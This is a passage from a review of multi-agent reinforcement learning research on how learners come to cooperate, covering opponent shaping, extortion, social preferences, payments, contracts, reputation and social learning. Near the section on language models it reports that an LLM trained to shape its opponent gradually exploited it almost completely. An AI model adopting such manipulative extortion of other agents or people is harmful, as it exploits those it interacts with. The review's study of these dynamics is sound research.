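where the sum runs over earlier steps k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. The bracket records how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far, and A₂(t) is the other agent's current advantage. The sign of their product determines the effect of the extra term:

| Interaction so far, for agent 1 | Current move helps agent 2 | Current move hurts agent 2 |
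|---|---|---|
| Good | Agent 1 repeats its action more | Agent 1 repeats it less |
| Bad | Agent 1 repeats it less | Agent 1 repeats it more |

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the bracket is 2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 3 = 4.4, and agent 1 learns to cooperate in that situation. If the bracket is −2, the modified advantage is −6.4, and agent 1 learns not to cooperate. The update therefore produces reciprocity directly. Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on how the policies are parameterised, LOLA contains a shaping term of the same general form.

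In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. In a version of the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect couldn't exploit them.

### Why shapers need naive partners

These methods show that shapers can cooperate, but not why two agents that each try to exploit the other's learning should end up cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation and a new method. As in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), a single network both plays the game and shapes its partner's learning. Its memory spans many episodes, so it can observe how its partner's behavior changes as the partner learns.

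The new method changes how the agent assigns credit. A naive learner usually updates its policy after a batch of games played in parallel. In a batch of 1,000, a single move contributes only about a thousandth of the update, but the update affects all 1,000 games in every later episode. Meulemans and colleagues therefore credit each move with the later returns from the whole batch, and add up these small effects so that they don't vanish. When they trained the same network with M-FOS's update, which gives too much weight to the current episode, the whole group ended up defecting.

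In their analysis of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a learning-aware agent that trains against naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts by always defecting. When two of these extorting agents then train against each other, both become cooperative. A group of only learning-aware agents that all start by defecting never stops defecting, but a group that also includes naive learners does.

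A mixed group of naive learners and other learning-aware agents puts two pressures on a learning-aware agent to cooperate. Naive learners change quickly enough for the agent to see, within its memory, that rewarding cooperation makes them cooperate more, so it has a reason to stop always defecting. Other learning-aware agents change too slowly for it to see this effect, but they resist exploitation and so reward a more cooperative reply.

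This also explains an odd result with LOLA. When Meulemans and colleagues let LOLA agents look only a few steps ahead, the agents cooperated. With many steps, each agent tried to extort the other and their rewards were low, although they hadn't learned to defect unconditionally. An agent that looks further ahead simulates a naive learner whose policy has moved far from the partner's actual one, so it learns to exploit that simulated learner instead of dealing with its real partner.

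### Cooperation from varied opponents

Needing separate naive learners is a serious limitation, since in practice nobody may be willing to be one. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues showed that one agent can both act as a naive learner and shape others. Their agents are small recurrent networks that remember the whole episode. Each agent adapts through context within an episode, which lets others shape it, and learns to shape others through training between episodes.

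The experiment used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. Each episode lasted 100 rounds. A learning agent spent half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy, which consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

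Weis and colleagues tried a standard actor-critic method and predictive policy improvement, which trains a network to predict the next observation, action and reward. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then favours actions that led to higher simulated returns. Before learning from the agent's own games, the network trained on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. Across ten random seeds, agents trained with either method converged on cooperation.

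The researchers then took the process apart, using the predictive agents:

1. **Adaptation.** They began with the agent described earlier, which had trained only against random fixed strategies and learned to find the best reply within an episode.
2. **Extortion.** They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt within each episode, and the new agent learned to use this to push it into unfair cooperation.
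3. **Mutual shaping.** They paired two of these extortioners and let both learn. Within an episode, each one's pressure led the other to cooperate more. Training then reinforced this change, and over many episodes the pair became cooperative.
4. **Mixed training.** In the full experiment all this happens together. The fixed strategies keep rewarding agents for adapting, so the agents remain open to each other's pressure.

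The third step differs from the case of two fixed extortioners, which end in permanent defection, because its agents can adapt. The partner of one of Press and Dyson's extortioners earns more by cooperating than by defecting (1.91 against 1 in the example above), so a partner that can adapt cooperates. When both agents can adapt, both cooperate more, and training can also gradually change the terms each offers the other.

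Two ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time, support this account. In the first, Weis and colleagues told each agent its opponent's identity at the start, giving the exact probabilities for a fixed strategy or a marker for another learner. In the second, they removed the fixed strategies, so that agents met only other learners, and for the predictive agents they also replaced the initial training games with random moves. Agents collapsed into mutual defection in both cases. The first result is stronger evidence because the agents still met the same variety of opponents. They no longer needed to infer from behaviour whom they were facing, and that inference was how another learner could influence them.

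The evidence for the third step is weaker with the actor-critic method. Over five seeds, pairs of extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defecting, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The same method did produce cooperation in the full experiment, where the fixed strategies were present throughout.

Although no central coordinator chose the agents' actions or altered their rewards, cooperation depended on how the designers chose each agent's partners, half of whom were random. Outside the laboratory, there may be nobody to arrange such a mix.

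### Building reciprocity into the agent

Another approach is to design an agent that reciprocates and see whether ordinary learners adjust to it. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, did this with an agent that never sees its partner's rewards. It estimates them by putting itself in the partner's place. If Q(a, b) is the agent's estimate of its own return from playing a against b, it adds a second estimate with the roles reversed:

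Q_coop(a, b) = Q(a, b) + α Q(b̂, a),

where b̂ is the partner's predicted reply to a, and α sets how much the partner's side counts. In a single round that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 4 and 0 when one agent exploits the other, with α = 1, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and exploitation 4 + 0 = 4. The agent thus pursues an estimate of the joint payoff. A second version subtracts the estimate instead of adding it, which gives a policy that sets out to harm the partner.

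The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how far the partner's moves fall short of what it expects from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. This is a form of tit-for-tat that tolerates small lapses and works in games without an explicit "cooperate" action.

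The switching is essential. Paired with an ordinary PPO learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that only cooperated earned 0.7 a round while the learner earned 3.7. With switching, the joint payoff was much higher:

| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO with a switching agent, both learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
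| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the traveller's dilemma, each agent names a number from 2 to 10, and whichever names the lower number gets a bonus at the other's expense. The joint payoff in this game rose to 19.3 with a switching agent that Morri and colleagues had trained beforehand.

The PPO learners cooperated out of self-interest, because the agent's response made defection less rewarding than cooperation. Morri and colleagues wrote the agent's switching rule and set its threshold, so the reciprocity was designed rather than learned. The method also depends on the two agents having similar roles, since otherwise the agent's own values would be a poor estimate of its partner's.

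### Does mutual extortion lead to cooperation elsewhere?

Mutual extortion doesn't always produce cooperation. Two fixed extortioners defect forever, LOLA agents that look far ahead earn little, and some pairs of actor-critic extortioners return to defection. It is more defensible to say that agents cooperate when each can influence the other and be influenced in turn, and something in training preserves both abilities. The main experiments behind this claim involve two equally capable agents in a simple game.

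**Larger groups.** Each agent has much less influence over the others in a larger group. In a two-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, a token returns 0.8 to the agent that gave it. If the partner responds by giving a token too, the first giver gets another 0.8 and comes out ahead. With seven players, a token returns only 0.23, so at least four of the other six would have to do the same for the first giver to come out ahead. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* notes that a single player has very limited control over the others, especially when players make mistakes.

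Shaping methods can still work in groups. Duque and colleagues report the best results to that date on a version of the Harvest game from the Melting Pot suite. Their formula also covers more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents its extra term as a sum of the other agents' advantages. However, the term for how the interaction has gone so far is the same for every other agent, so an agent that has suffered from one free-rider will become less helpful to all of them. This brings back the problem of punishing the whole group for one member's behaviour.

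**Unequal power.** If only one agent can shape the other, little pushes it from extortion to cooperation. M-FOS kept exploiting naive learners, and the learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues cooperated with each other while still extorting the naive learners in their group. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* suggests that a partner's resistance is also less effective when the extortioner earns extra for coming out ahead.

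However, *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies, which don't give in to extortion, can move an extortioner towards fairness if the extortioner is itself learning. Morri and colleagues' cooperative agents also reached the best joint outcome when one agent's payoffs were quite different from the other's, such as 7 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. But those agents had equal abilities and were built to help each other, so this result doesn't show that a weaker agent can escape extortion.

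In Lu and colleagues' tests, the pattern from the prisoner's dilemma carried over to the Coin Game, a richer environment. Two M-FOS agents cooperated and scored 20.56 each, while two PPO agents scored 4.25 each. When M-FOS played against PPO, a naive learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and PPO scored −24.62.

Meulemans and colleagues also ran experiments in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Clean Up in which agents can "zap" each other, which freezes the target for a while. Two learning-aware agents zapped each other less than agents trained with earlier methods and shared the cleaning more fairly. When paired with naive learners, learning-aware agents left more of the cleaning to their partners. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the earlier methods, because there was less zapping and the river was cleaner. Extortion can therefore be unfair to a partner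 without leaving it worse off than the available alternatives would.

Punishment was less useful in the same game when the difficulty was coordination. Morri and colleagues' switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training with a PPO learner, and the pair's joint reward was 16. The joint reward was 18 with an agent that always used the cooperative policy and 14 with two PPO learners. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and they don't suggest that retaliation helped.

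**Language models** already adapt to what happens in a conversation, and they have learned from a vast variety of human behaviour. Weis and colleagues see this as a reason to expect the same mechanism in language models, but their networks had just 128 hidden units and were trained only on the prisoner's dilemma.

So far there is better evidence that language models can use opponent shaping to extort than that shaping leads two of them to cooperate. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model trained to shape its opponent's learning consistently outscored one that learned in the ordinary way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply to a level that kept its opponent cooperating. After holding steady there, it slowly cooperated even less, until it was exploiting its opponent almost completely. Giving an ordinary learner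 a summary of all past interactions didn't produce this effect, so the ability came from training to shape, not just from having more information.

A longer history doesn't necessarily make a language model more cooperative either, as *The Memory Curse* showed in public goods games. That experiment didn't train the models against one another, so it doesn't show whether language models that learned to shape each other would develop as Weis and colleagues' small networks did.

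## Social preferences and incentives: changing what agents want

A reciprocating agent still pursues only its own reward. Cooperation can also come from changing the rewards that agents learn from. A designer can build concern for others, which economists call a social preference, into an agent's objective. Agents can instead change each other's rewards for cooperating through payments, contracts or their choice of partners.

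### Caring about others' rewards

The simplest social preference is prosocial reward sharing, in which agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ + w × (average reward of the other agents).

With two agents and w = 1, this is the sum of both payoffs, but a smaller weight can be enough to make cooperation the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma table, cooperating with a cooperator gives an agent 3 + 3w and defecting gives it 5, so cooperating is better if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, w only has to exceed 1/4.

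An agent with inequity aversion compares rewards instead of adding them. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents j. The weight α penalises disadvantageous inequity, which means having less than others, and serves as a crude model of envy. The weight β penalises advantageous inequity, having more than others, and models guilt. The table applies both preferences to the prisoner's dilemma, with w = 0.7, α = 1 and β = 0.5.

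| Agent's move, other's move | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Prosocial value | Inequity-averse value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 5.1 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 | 3.5 | −5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |

An agent that exploits a cooperator ends up 5 ahead, and guilt lowers its payoff by 2.5. The cooperator ends up 5 behind, and envy lowers its payoff by 5. The prosocial agent does better by cooperating whatever the other agent does. For two inequity-averse agents, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each prefers to cooperate if the other does, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

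In a game with many steps, agents earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues had them compare running totals in which older rewards count for less and less. In their 2018 experiments with groups of five, guilt led two agents to clean the river consistently in Clean Up, and the group collected far more apples than selfish learners did. Envy didn't help there, because fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

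In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could keep the trees alive by fining agents that picked too much, although the group lost a large amount of reward to these fines. In both games, the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty for inequity. This suggests that the preference worked partly by attaching an immediate loss to behaviour whose harm appears much later. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt helped only when most of the group had it.

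### Estimating how others are doing

These agents could read one another's rewards, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues replaced the rewards with estimates:

1. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
2. It applies this model to the other agents' observations and actions, to estimate what it would have earned in their place.
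3. It uses the estimates in an ordinary social preference, either by adding the result to its reward or by changing how strongly it reinforces each action.

One version also estimates what each agent is about to earn. Without this estimate, an agent that has just eaten an apple seems far ahead of one that has just cleaned the river, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. A strong aversion to being ahead can then stop agents from eating at all.

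The researchers trained five independent PPO learners in Clean Up. Averaged over eight runs, the returns per episode were:

| Agents | Whole group | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Prosocial, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

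Only the agents in the last row shared both the apples and the cleaning fairly evenly. They probably did better than the inequity-averse agents with true rewards because they had look-ahead, which the other group lacked and which roughly doubled production.

In Harvest, seven prosocial agents with true rewards together earned 657, but one agent earned about 560 of that. With estimated rewards, the group earned 416, about twice as much as selfish learners. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards fined each other so often that their average return was −1,935.

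The method hides only the rewards. During training, each agent still receives everyone's observations and actions, which separate owners might not want to share. The look-ahead also failed when agents saw only a 15-by-15 window, because it misjudged how well agents elsewhere on the map were doing. In another test, two of the five Clean Up agents valued apples twice as much as the other three did. The group still cooperated, but those two didn't get a larger share of the apples.

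Wei and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, combined altruism with fairness in one formula for two agents:

u = [ a × R_self^ρ + (1 − a) × R_other^ρ ]^(1/ρ).

R is the return from now on, so agents consider future rewards instead of past ones. The weight a sets how selfish an agent is. With ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality. The researchers used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 in Clean Up. With these settings, an agent values an outcome at 10 if it and its partner each get a return of 10. If it gets 0 and its partner gets 20, it values the outcome at 3.4, whereas the weighted sum would give 14.

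Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up in which cleaning failed half the time. With their method, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse pairs and none for selfish pairs or pairs that shared the average reward. The total reward per step was 0.31, against 0.18 for the best alternative. Stronger altruism increased the amount of cleaning, while stronger fairness mainly affected how evenly the agents divided it. The method also did best in Harvest, but that test used only one random seed. The paper, which uses the format of a 2022 conference, compares the method with older ones and doesn't show how it would do against newer ones. The method also requires agents to see each other's rewards.

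### Rewarding influence

Another preference requires no knowledge of others' rewards, true or estimated. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for changing what others do. Agent k's bonus is

cₖ = Σ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ],

where the sum runs over the other agents j. The first distribution gives agent j's probable next action after what k actually did. The second averages over everything k might have done instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ.

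Suppose k is equally likely to move or stay, and j goes north 90% of the time if k moves and 10% of the time if k stays. Overall, j goes north half the time, so when k moves and j can respond, the bonus is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If j ignored k, the bonus would be zero.

Groups with this bonus earned more in Clean Up and Harvest than groups that could see each other's actions but had no bonus. In one Clean Up run, an agent with the bonus moved only when it was going for an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that there was an apple the neighbour couldn't see. A central trainer computed the bonus in the first experiment, but in a later version each agent learned to predict the others from their observed actions.

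Influence can also be harmful. k gets the same bonus of 0.37 whether j goes north to escape k's beam or to reach an apple. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the bonus ignores whether influence benefits the agent or its targets. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that influence through messages is safer because a listener that learns from its own reward can ignore useless messages. That protects the listener only after it has learned which messages to ignore.

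### Paying other agents

Gifting gives each agent an extra action that sends a reward to another agent. It requires little information, but agents struggle to learn how giving can benefit them. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to timing. A gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, usually over several episodes, while ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode.

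Their remedy is a form of opponent shaping through payments:

1. Besides its policy, each agent has an incentive function that sets a reward for every other agent, depending on what that agent did.
2. Recipients add these incentives to their own rewards and update their policies.
3. The agents play again with the updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward in the new episode, minus the cost of the incentives it gave.

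In a two-player version of the lever game, one agent must lose 1 so that the other can leave and earn 10. If the second agent gives 2 to the first, the second ends up with 8 and the first with 1, and both are better off than if neither had moved. Agents with learned incentives consistently reached the highest combined reward in this game and found a nearly optimal division of labour in Clean Up.

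A giver must observe or estimate the others' observations, actions and rewards, and know that they learn by reinforcement. Payments can also support a very unequal outcome. In *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in the two-player Coin Game, where one agent apparently collected most of the coins while paying the other to go elsewhere. When they tested gifting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents ended up in mutual defection.

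Phan and colleagues' method, mutual acknowledgment, requires only an agent's own rewards and messages from its neighbours. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its neighbours a token worth 1. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward, then replies with +1 if it is also doing at least as well as it expected and −1 if it is not. An agent that gains by making a neighbour worse off therefore receives a penalty. The method produced more cooperation than gifting or learned incentives in the four-player Coin Game and in Harvest with 12 agents.

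The token has to be the right size. In the four-player Coin Game, a larger token often let one agent "bribe" the others to stay away from the coins. In Harvest, with a token of 4, most agents gained more by rewarding each other for doing nothing than by picking apples. Unreliable communication harmed cooperation more in the Coin Game, where a 10% failure rate already reduced it, than in Harvest, where agents coped with rates up to 40%.

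In January 2026, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, replaced the fixed token with reward differences. An agent that is doing at least as well as expected reports its latest reward. The neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that number, and both adjust their rewards by the difference. If one agent keeps exploiting the other, their payoffs end up swapped:

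| Agent's move, other's move | Original payoff | With a token of 1 | With reward differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods remove the advantage of defecting at these payoffs. If all the original payoffs were ten times larger, swapping would still work, but with tokens an agent facing a cooperator would get 49 for defecting and only 32 for cooperating. Tokens also increase the total reward, since two cooperators receive 5 each instead of the 3 the game gives them.

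Altmann and colleagues varied the scale of the rewards during training in four ways. Reward differences sustained cooperation throughout, apart from brief dips when all rewards were close to zero. Fixed tokens mostly failed to sustain it, and learned incentives succeeded only in the four-player Coin Game. Inequity aversion also did badly, but this is weak evidence against it. Altmann and colleagues set the guilt weight β to 0.05, the value that had worked best for Hughes and colleagues, but β has to be at least 1/3 to remove the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma Altmann and colleagues used.

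The method depends on honest reports. A defector can avoid the penalty for a while by not reporting its reward, and a false reply can penalise an innocent neighbour. The tests changed the scale of all agents' rewards equally, so they don't show what happens when only some agents' rewards change.

### Contracts

Contracts move existing reward from one agent to another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents could agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator gives the cooperator 3 points of its reward. The defector would then get 2 instead of 5, and the cooperator would get 3 instead of 0, so each agent would do better by cooperating whatever the other did.

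Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied voluntary, binding contracts of this kind, with payments that depend on the state of the game. They proved that if all agents observe the whole game and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is best for the group. In such an equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating at any point, even after others have deviated. The theorem doesn't guarantee that learners will find these contracts, and they had to develop a special training method to get good results.

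Contracts can also require particular actions, but such contracts are harder to write and enforce. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that agents would have to specify them for every joint action in every state. A payment contract is simpler, but somebody still has to verify that its conditions have been met and make the agents pay.

### Reputation and partner choice

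With reputations, an agent can respond to how a stranger treated others. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired 500 Q-learners at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw its own reputation and its partner's. After each round, a central rule called a social norm gave every agent a new reputation:

| Norm | Cooperated with good | Cooperated with bad | Defected against good | Defected against bad | Result |
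|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Image score | Good | Good | Bad | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

Both successful norms let an agent defect against a bad partner without losing its good reputation. Under image scoring, punishing a defector makes the punisher look like a defector too. Under shunning, anyone who meets a bad partner becomes bad whatever it does, so bad reputations spread.

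Even a good norm works only if enough agents follow it. At first, agents that cooperated only with good partners competed with unconditional defectors. Once the number of these conditional cooperators passed a threshold, the population shifted rapidly to cooperation. Stern judging had the lower threshold of the two successful norms. The experiment assumed that agents were always judged on accurate information about what they did.

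An agent that can choose its partners can avoid defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving from mutual defection with one partner to mutual cooperation with another raises its payoff from 1 to 3. To do this, it must recognise individuals, know something about their past, and find a cooperator willing to deal with it. Partner choice can also attract exploiters to cooperators, which is how Son, Hailes and Musolesi explained the low cooperation among their learners. It doesn't help with a shared river, because the agents who clean it can't choose who benefits from the clean water.

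### A coordinator under another name?

Critics can object that built-in social preferences and reputation ledgers in effect bring back a central coordinator. A designer who gives every agent a preference for fairness decides what the whole group will value, and whoever runs a reputation ledger changes the rewards agents can expect while they are still learning.

A designer who installs preferences before learning begins is not a central coordinator in the strict sense, because nobody intervenes afterwards. But the designer can still have a great deal of control over the result. Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 settings for five-agent Clean Up. The setting with the highest total return left the poorest agent with about 5 in the final test, while the one they selected for both production and balance left it with 252. The choice of criterion largely determined how the agents would divide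 the apples. The designer's control is even clearer in Chiva Gil's experiment, where changing the central norm could turn a cooperative population into one that defected.

These experiments don't support the idea that selection could produce social preferences without a designer, as evolution may have done in humans. Hughes and colleagues left open whether inequity aversion could evolve among reinforcement learners, and defectors could exploit their "guilty" agents, which were penalised for earning more than others. Because defectors earn more than the prosocial agents they exploit, selection for individual reward would favour defectors unless cooperators mostly met each other. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work that evolved agents' internal rewards, but it based selection on other agents' performance, a rule that somebody had to choose.

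There is better evidence that agents can learn incentives locally. Yang and colleagues had each agent learn which others to reward, and by how much, to increase its own reward. One implementation was fully decentralised. But the designers provided the way to send rewards and made every recipient treat them as its own. Methods based on mutual acknowledgment and reward differences also work through local messages, but their designers wrote the rules of exchange too.

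Agents might also run the institutions themselves. In the lever game with five agents, Mohamed and colleagues had each agent keep its own ledger of how well everyone had done in past episodes. This spread the burden of pulling the lever and raised the poorest agent's return from −1 to 1.27, although the group's total fell from 17 to about 13. Language-model agents have also run a sanctioning institution that they chose to join. In both cases, the researchers wrote the rules. Chiva Gil plans to replace the central ledger with gossip between agents, which would test whether reputations still support cooperation when the gossip can be mistaken or dishonest.

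## Social learning: gaining from what others have found out

Agents can also benefit from one another without reciprocating, paying each other or caring about each other's rewards. In social learning, an agent acquires behaviour or knowledge from what other agents do or produce, instead of from its own trials. Biologists use a similar definition, which *Conservatism and "copy-if-better" in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (van Leeuwen and Call, 2016) takes from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. It covers learning from another animal's products as well as from the animal itself. Products matter most for language models, which learn from text without seeing anyone write it.

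The agent that others copy doesn't have to cooperate, or even notice. Suppose an expert robot pushes a lever with its left arm to open a gate, then drives through to a charger. A novice could gain from this in several ways:

| Kind of learning | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Copying actions | The novice pushes the lever with its own left arm |
| Copying goals | The novice sees that the gate has to be open and finds its own way to open it |
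| Following | The novice drives through behind the expert, and may never learn about the lever |
| Teaching | The expert changes its behaviour to help, for example by repeating the push slowly |
| Training on recorded demonstrations | A developer records what the expert observed and did, then trains the novice to choose the same action after the same observation |

Only teaching takes effort from the expert. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* that people copy even actions that serve no purpose, while chimpanzees tend to copy goals.

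Imitation learning trains a novice on recorded demonstrations, which include the expert's observations and actions. A social learner sees the expert only from outside, and only while the expert is in view, so it has to work out which of its own movements would have the same effect as the expert's.

### Why ordinary learners ignored the experts

Independent learners treat other agents as part of the environment, so they can miss what an expert shows them. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) placed novices on a 13-by-13 grid with three goal tiles, which they had to visit repeatedly in a hidden order. Agents always earned 1 for the first tile they visited and another 1 for each further tile in the right order, but lost 1.5 for a wrong tile. Two experts shared the grid and collected their own rewards. Every agent's colour shifted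 from red to blue as it earned more, so novices could see who was doing well.

Agents that trained alone learned to stop after the first tile, for a return of 1. Ordinary PPO learners that trained beside the experts did the same in every run.

The researchers explain this with a simpler task, in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Only the goal brings a reward. A basic policy-gradient method adjusts the policy by

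∇J = Σ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where Rₜ is the reward still to come after step t. If a novice watches an expert open the door but doesn't reach the goal itself, every Rₜ is zero, and so is the gradient. The demonstration has no effect on the policy. Q-learning has much the same problem. After many episodes without reward, all its estimates are close to zero, and zero then looks like the right value for the open door too.

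Ndousse and colleagues addressed this problem by adding an auxiliary prediction loss, which trained the novice's network to predict its next observation from its current observation and chosen action. At first, the novice predicts poorly what it will see when an expert opens a door, so it can learn from the error even when it earns no reward. To predict scenes with experts in them, the network also has to learn what the experts are likely to do. The loss doesn't reward copying, so the novice still follows an expert only when doing so earns reward.

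With the prediction loss, most of the five training runs produced novices that outperformed the experts, while the rest failed to learn the task. The successful novices waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties for wrong ones, then followed it once it had found the correct order. This was free-riding, although it took nothing away from the expert. When the researchers removed the penalties, novices no longer learned to rely on experts.

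Ndousse and colleagues then moved the trained agents, without further training, to three new environments: a version with four goals, a building with four rooms, and a maze. Each contained experts that knew the environment. Agents that had learned to use experts followed them and did far better than agents that had trained alone. Agents trained on recorded demonstrations did worse than the original experts in all three environments, because what they had learned about experts' behavior in one environment was of little use in another.

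Relying on experts also had a drawback. After about 500,000 episodes, one novice followed experts when they were present and hardly explored when they weren't. The researchers then switched it to a mix of 75% solo episodes and 25% with experts. It kept its ability to use experts, and when alone it did better than agents that had only trained alone. The researchers report this test for a single training run, so the best mix is still unknown.

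### Remembering a demonstration

These novices could follow an expert, but they didn't learn to remember a demonstration and repeat it after the expert had left. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to do this in a three-dimensional version of the task, with hills and obstacles. Agents earned rewards for visiting the goals in the correct order or its reverse. With n goals, an agent that guesses has a 2/(n − 1)! chance of picking a rewarded order, which is 1 in 3 with four goals and 1 in 12 with five.

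Their training combined several ingredients:

- a network with memory;
- a scripted expert that appeared and disappeared at random during an episode;
- an attention loss, which trained the network to predict where the other player was;
- a curriculum that made the worlds harder as the agent improved.

Agents scored zero without the memory, the expert or the attention loss. When the expert never left, agents learned to follow it but couldn't carry on alone.

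The researchers measured cultural transmission (CT) by comparing the agent's score in three conditions with the expert's score E:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

The expert stays for the whole episode in the first condition (A_full), leaves halfway in the second (A_half) and never appears in the third (A_solo). An agent that ignores the expert has a CT near 0. An agent that matches the expert while it is there and earns nothing otherwise gets ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. One that also remembers what it saw gets close to 1.

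In a simple world with four goals, agents first learned to move about, then to follow the expert, when CT rose to 0.75. As they learned to remember, CT approached 1. It then fell back towards 0 while their scores kept rising, because they had learned to find the order of the goals by experimenting and no longer needed the expert. Agents that trained without an expert never reached this stage, so copying had been a step towards learning alone.

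Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed a test from animal studies to check whether an agent was copying an expert, since it could score highly in the expert's presence without copying. Both directions around the goals give equal reward, so an agent that isn't copying has no reason to prefer the expert's direction. In 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the expert's direction.

When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent copied it just as faithfully and kept repeating it after the expert had gone, incurring penalties. The researchers attribute this to training only with near-perfect experts, and suggest training with experts of varying quality. The agent, trained without human data, could also learn from recorded human movements, but all the recordings came from one member of the research team.

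An earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), explains when copying is not worth learning. The expert's behaviour adds no information if the agent sees the complete state, keeps a separate value for every state, and receives rewards that the expert doesn't affect. The agent can then already see everything that determines its rewards. But in both navigation experiments, the expert's movements revealed an order that the novice couldn't see.

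### What simple copying passes on

An agent that copies moves might learn only the moves. In April 2026, Keßler and colleagues tested how much more it could pick up, using 1,000 simulated grid worlds with walls and four possible reward sites. A novice spent ten episodes with an expert and ten without. It never tried to infer the expert's goals or beliefs, and used one of two simple rules:

- **Decision biasing** mixes the novice's own policy with moves that bring it closer to where it last saw the expert.
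- **Value shaping** adds a bonus to the novice's estimate Q(s, a) whenever it sees the expert take action a in state s.

The researchers combined each rule with two kinds of learner. The model-free learner was an ordinary Q-learner, while the model-based one also learned which moves led where and used that knowledge to practise in simulation between real moves.

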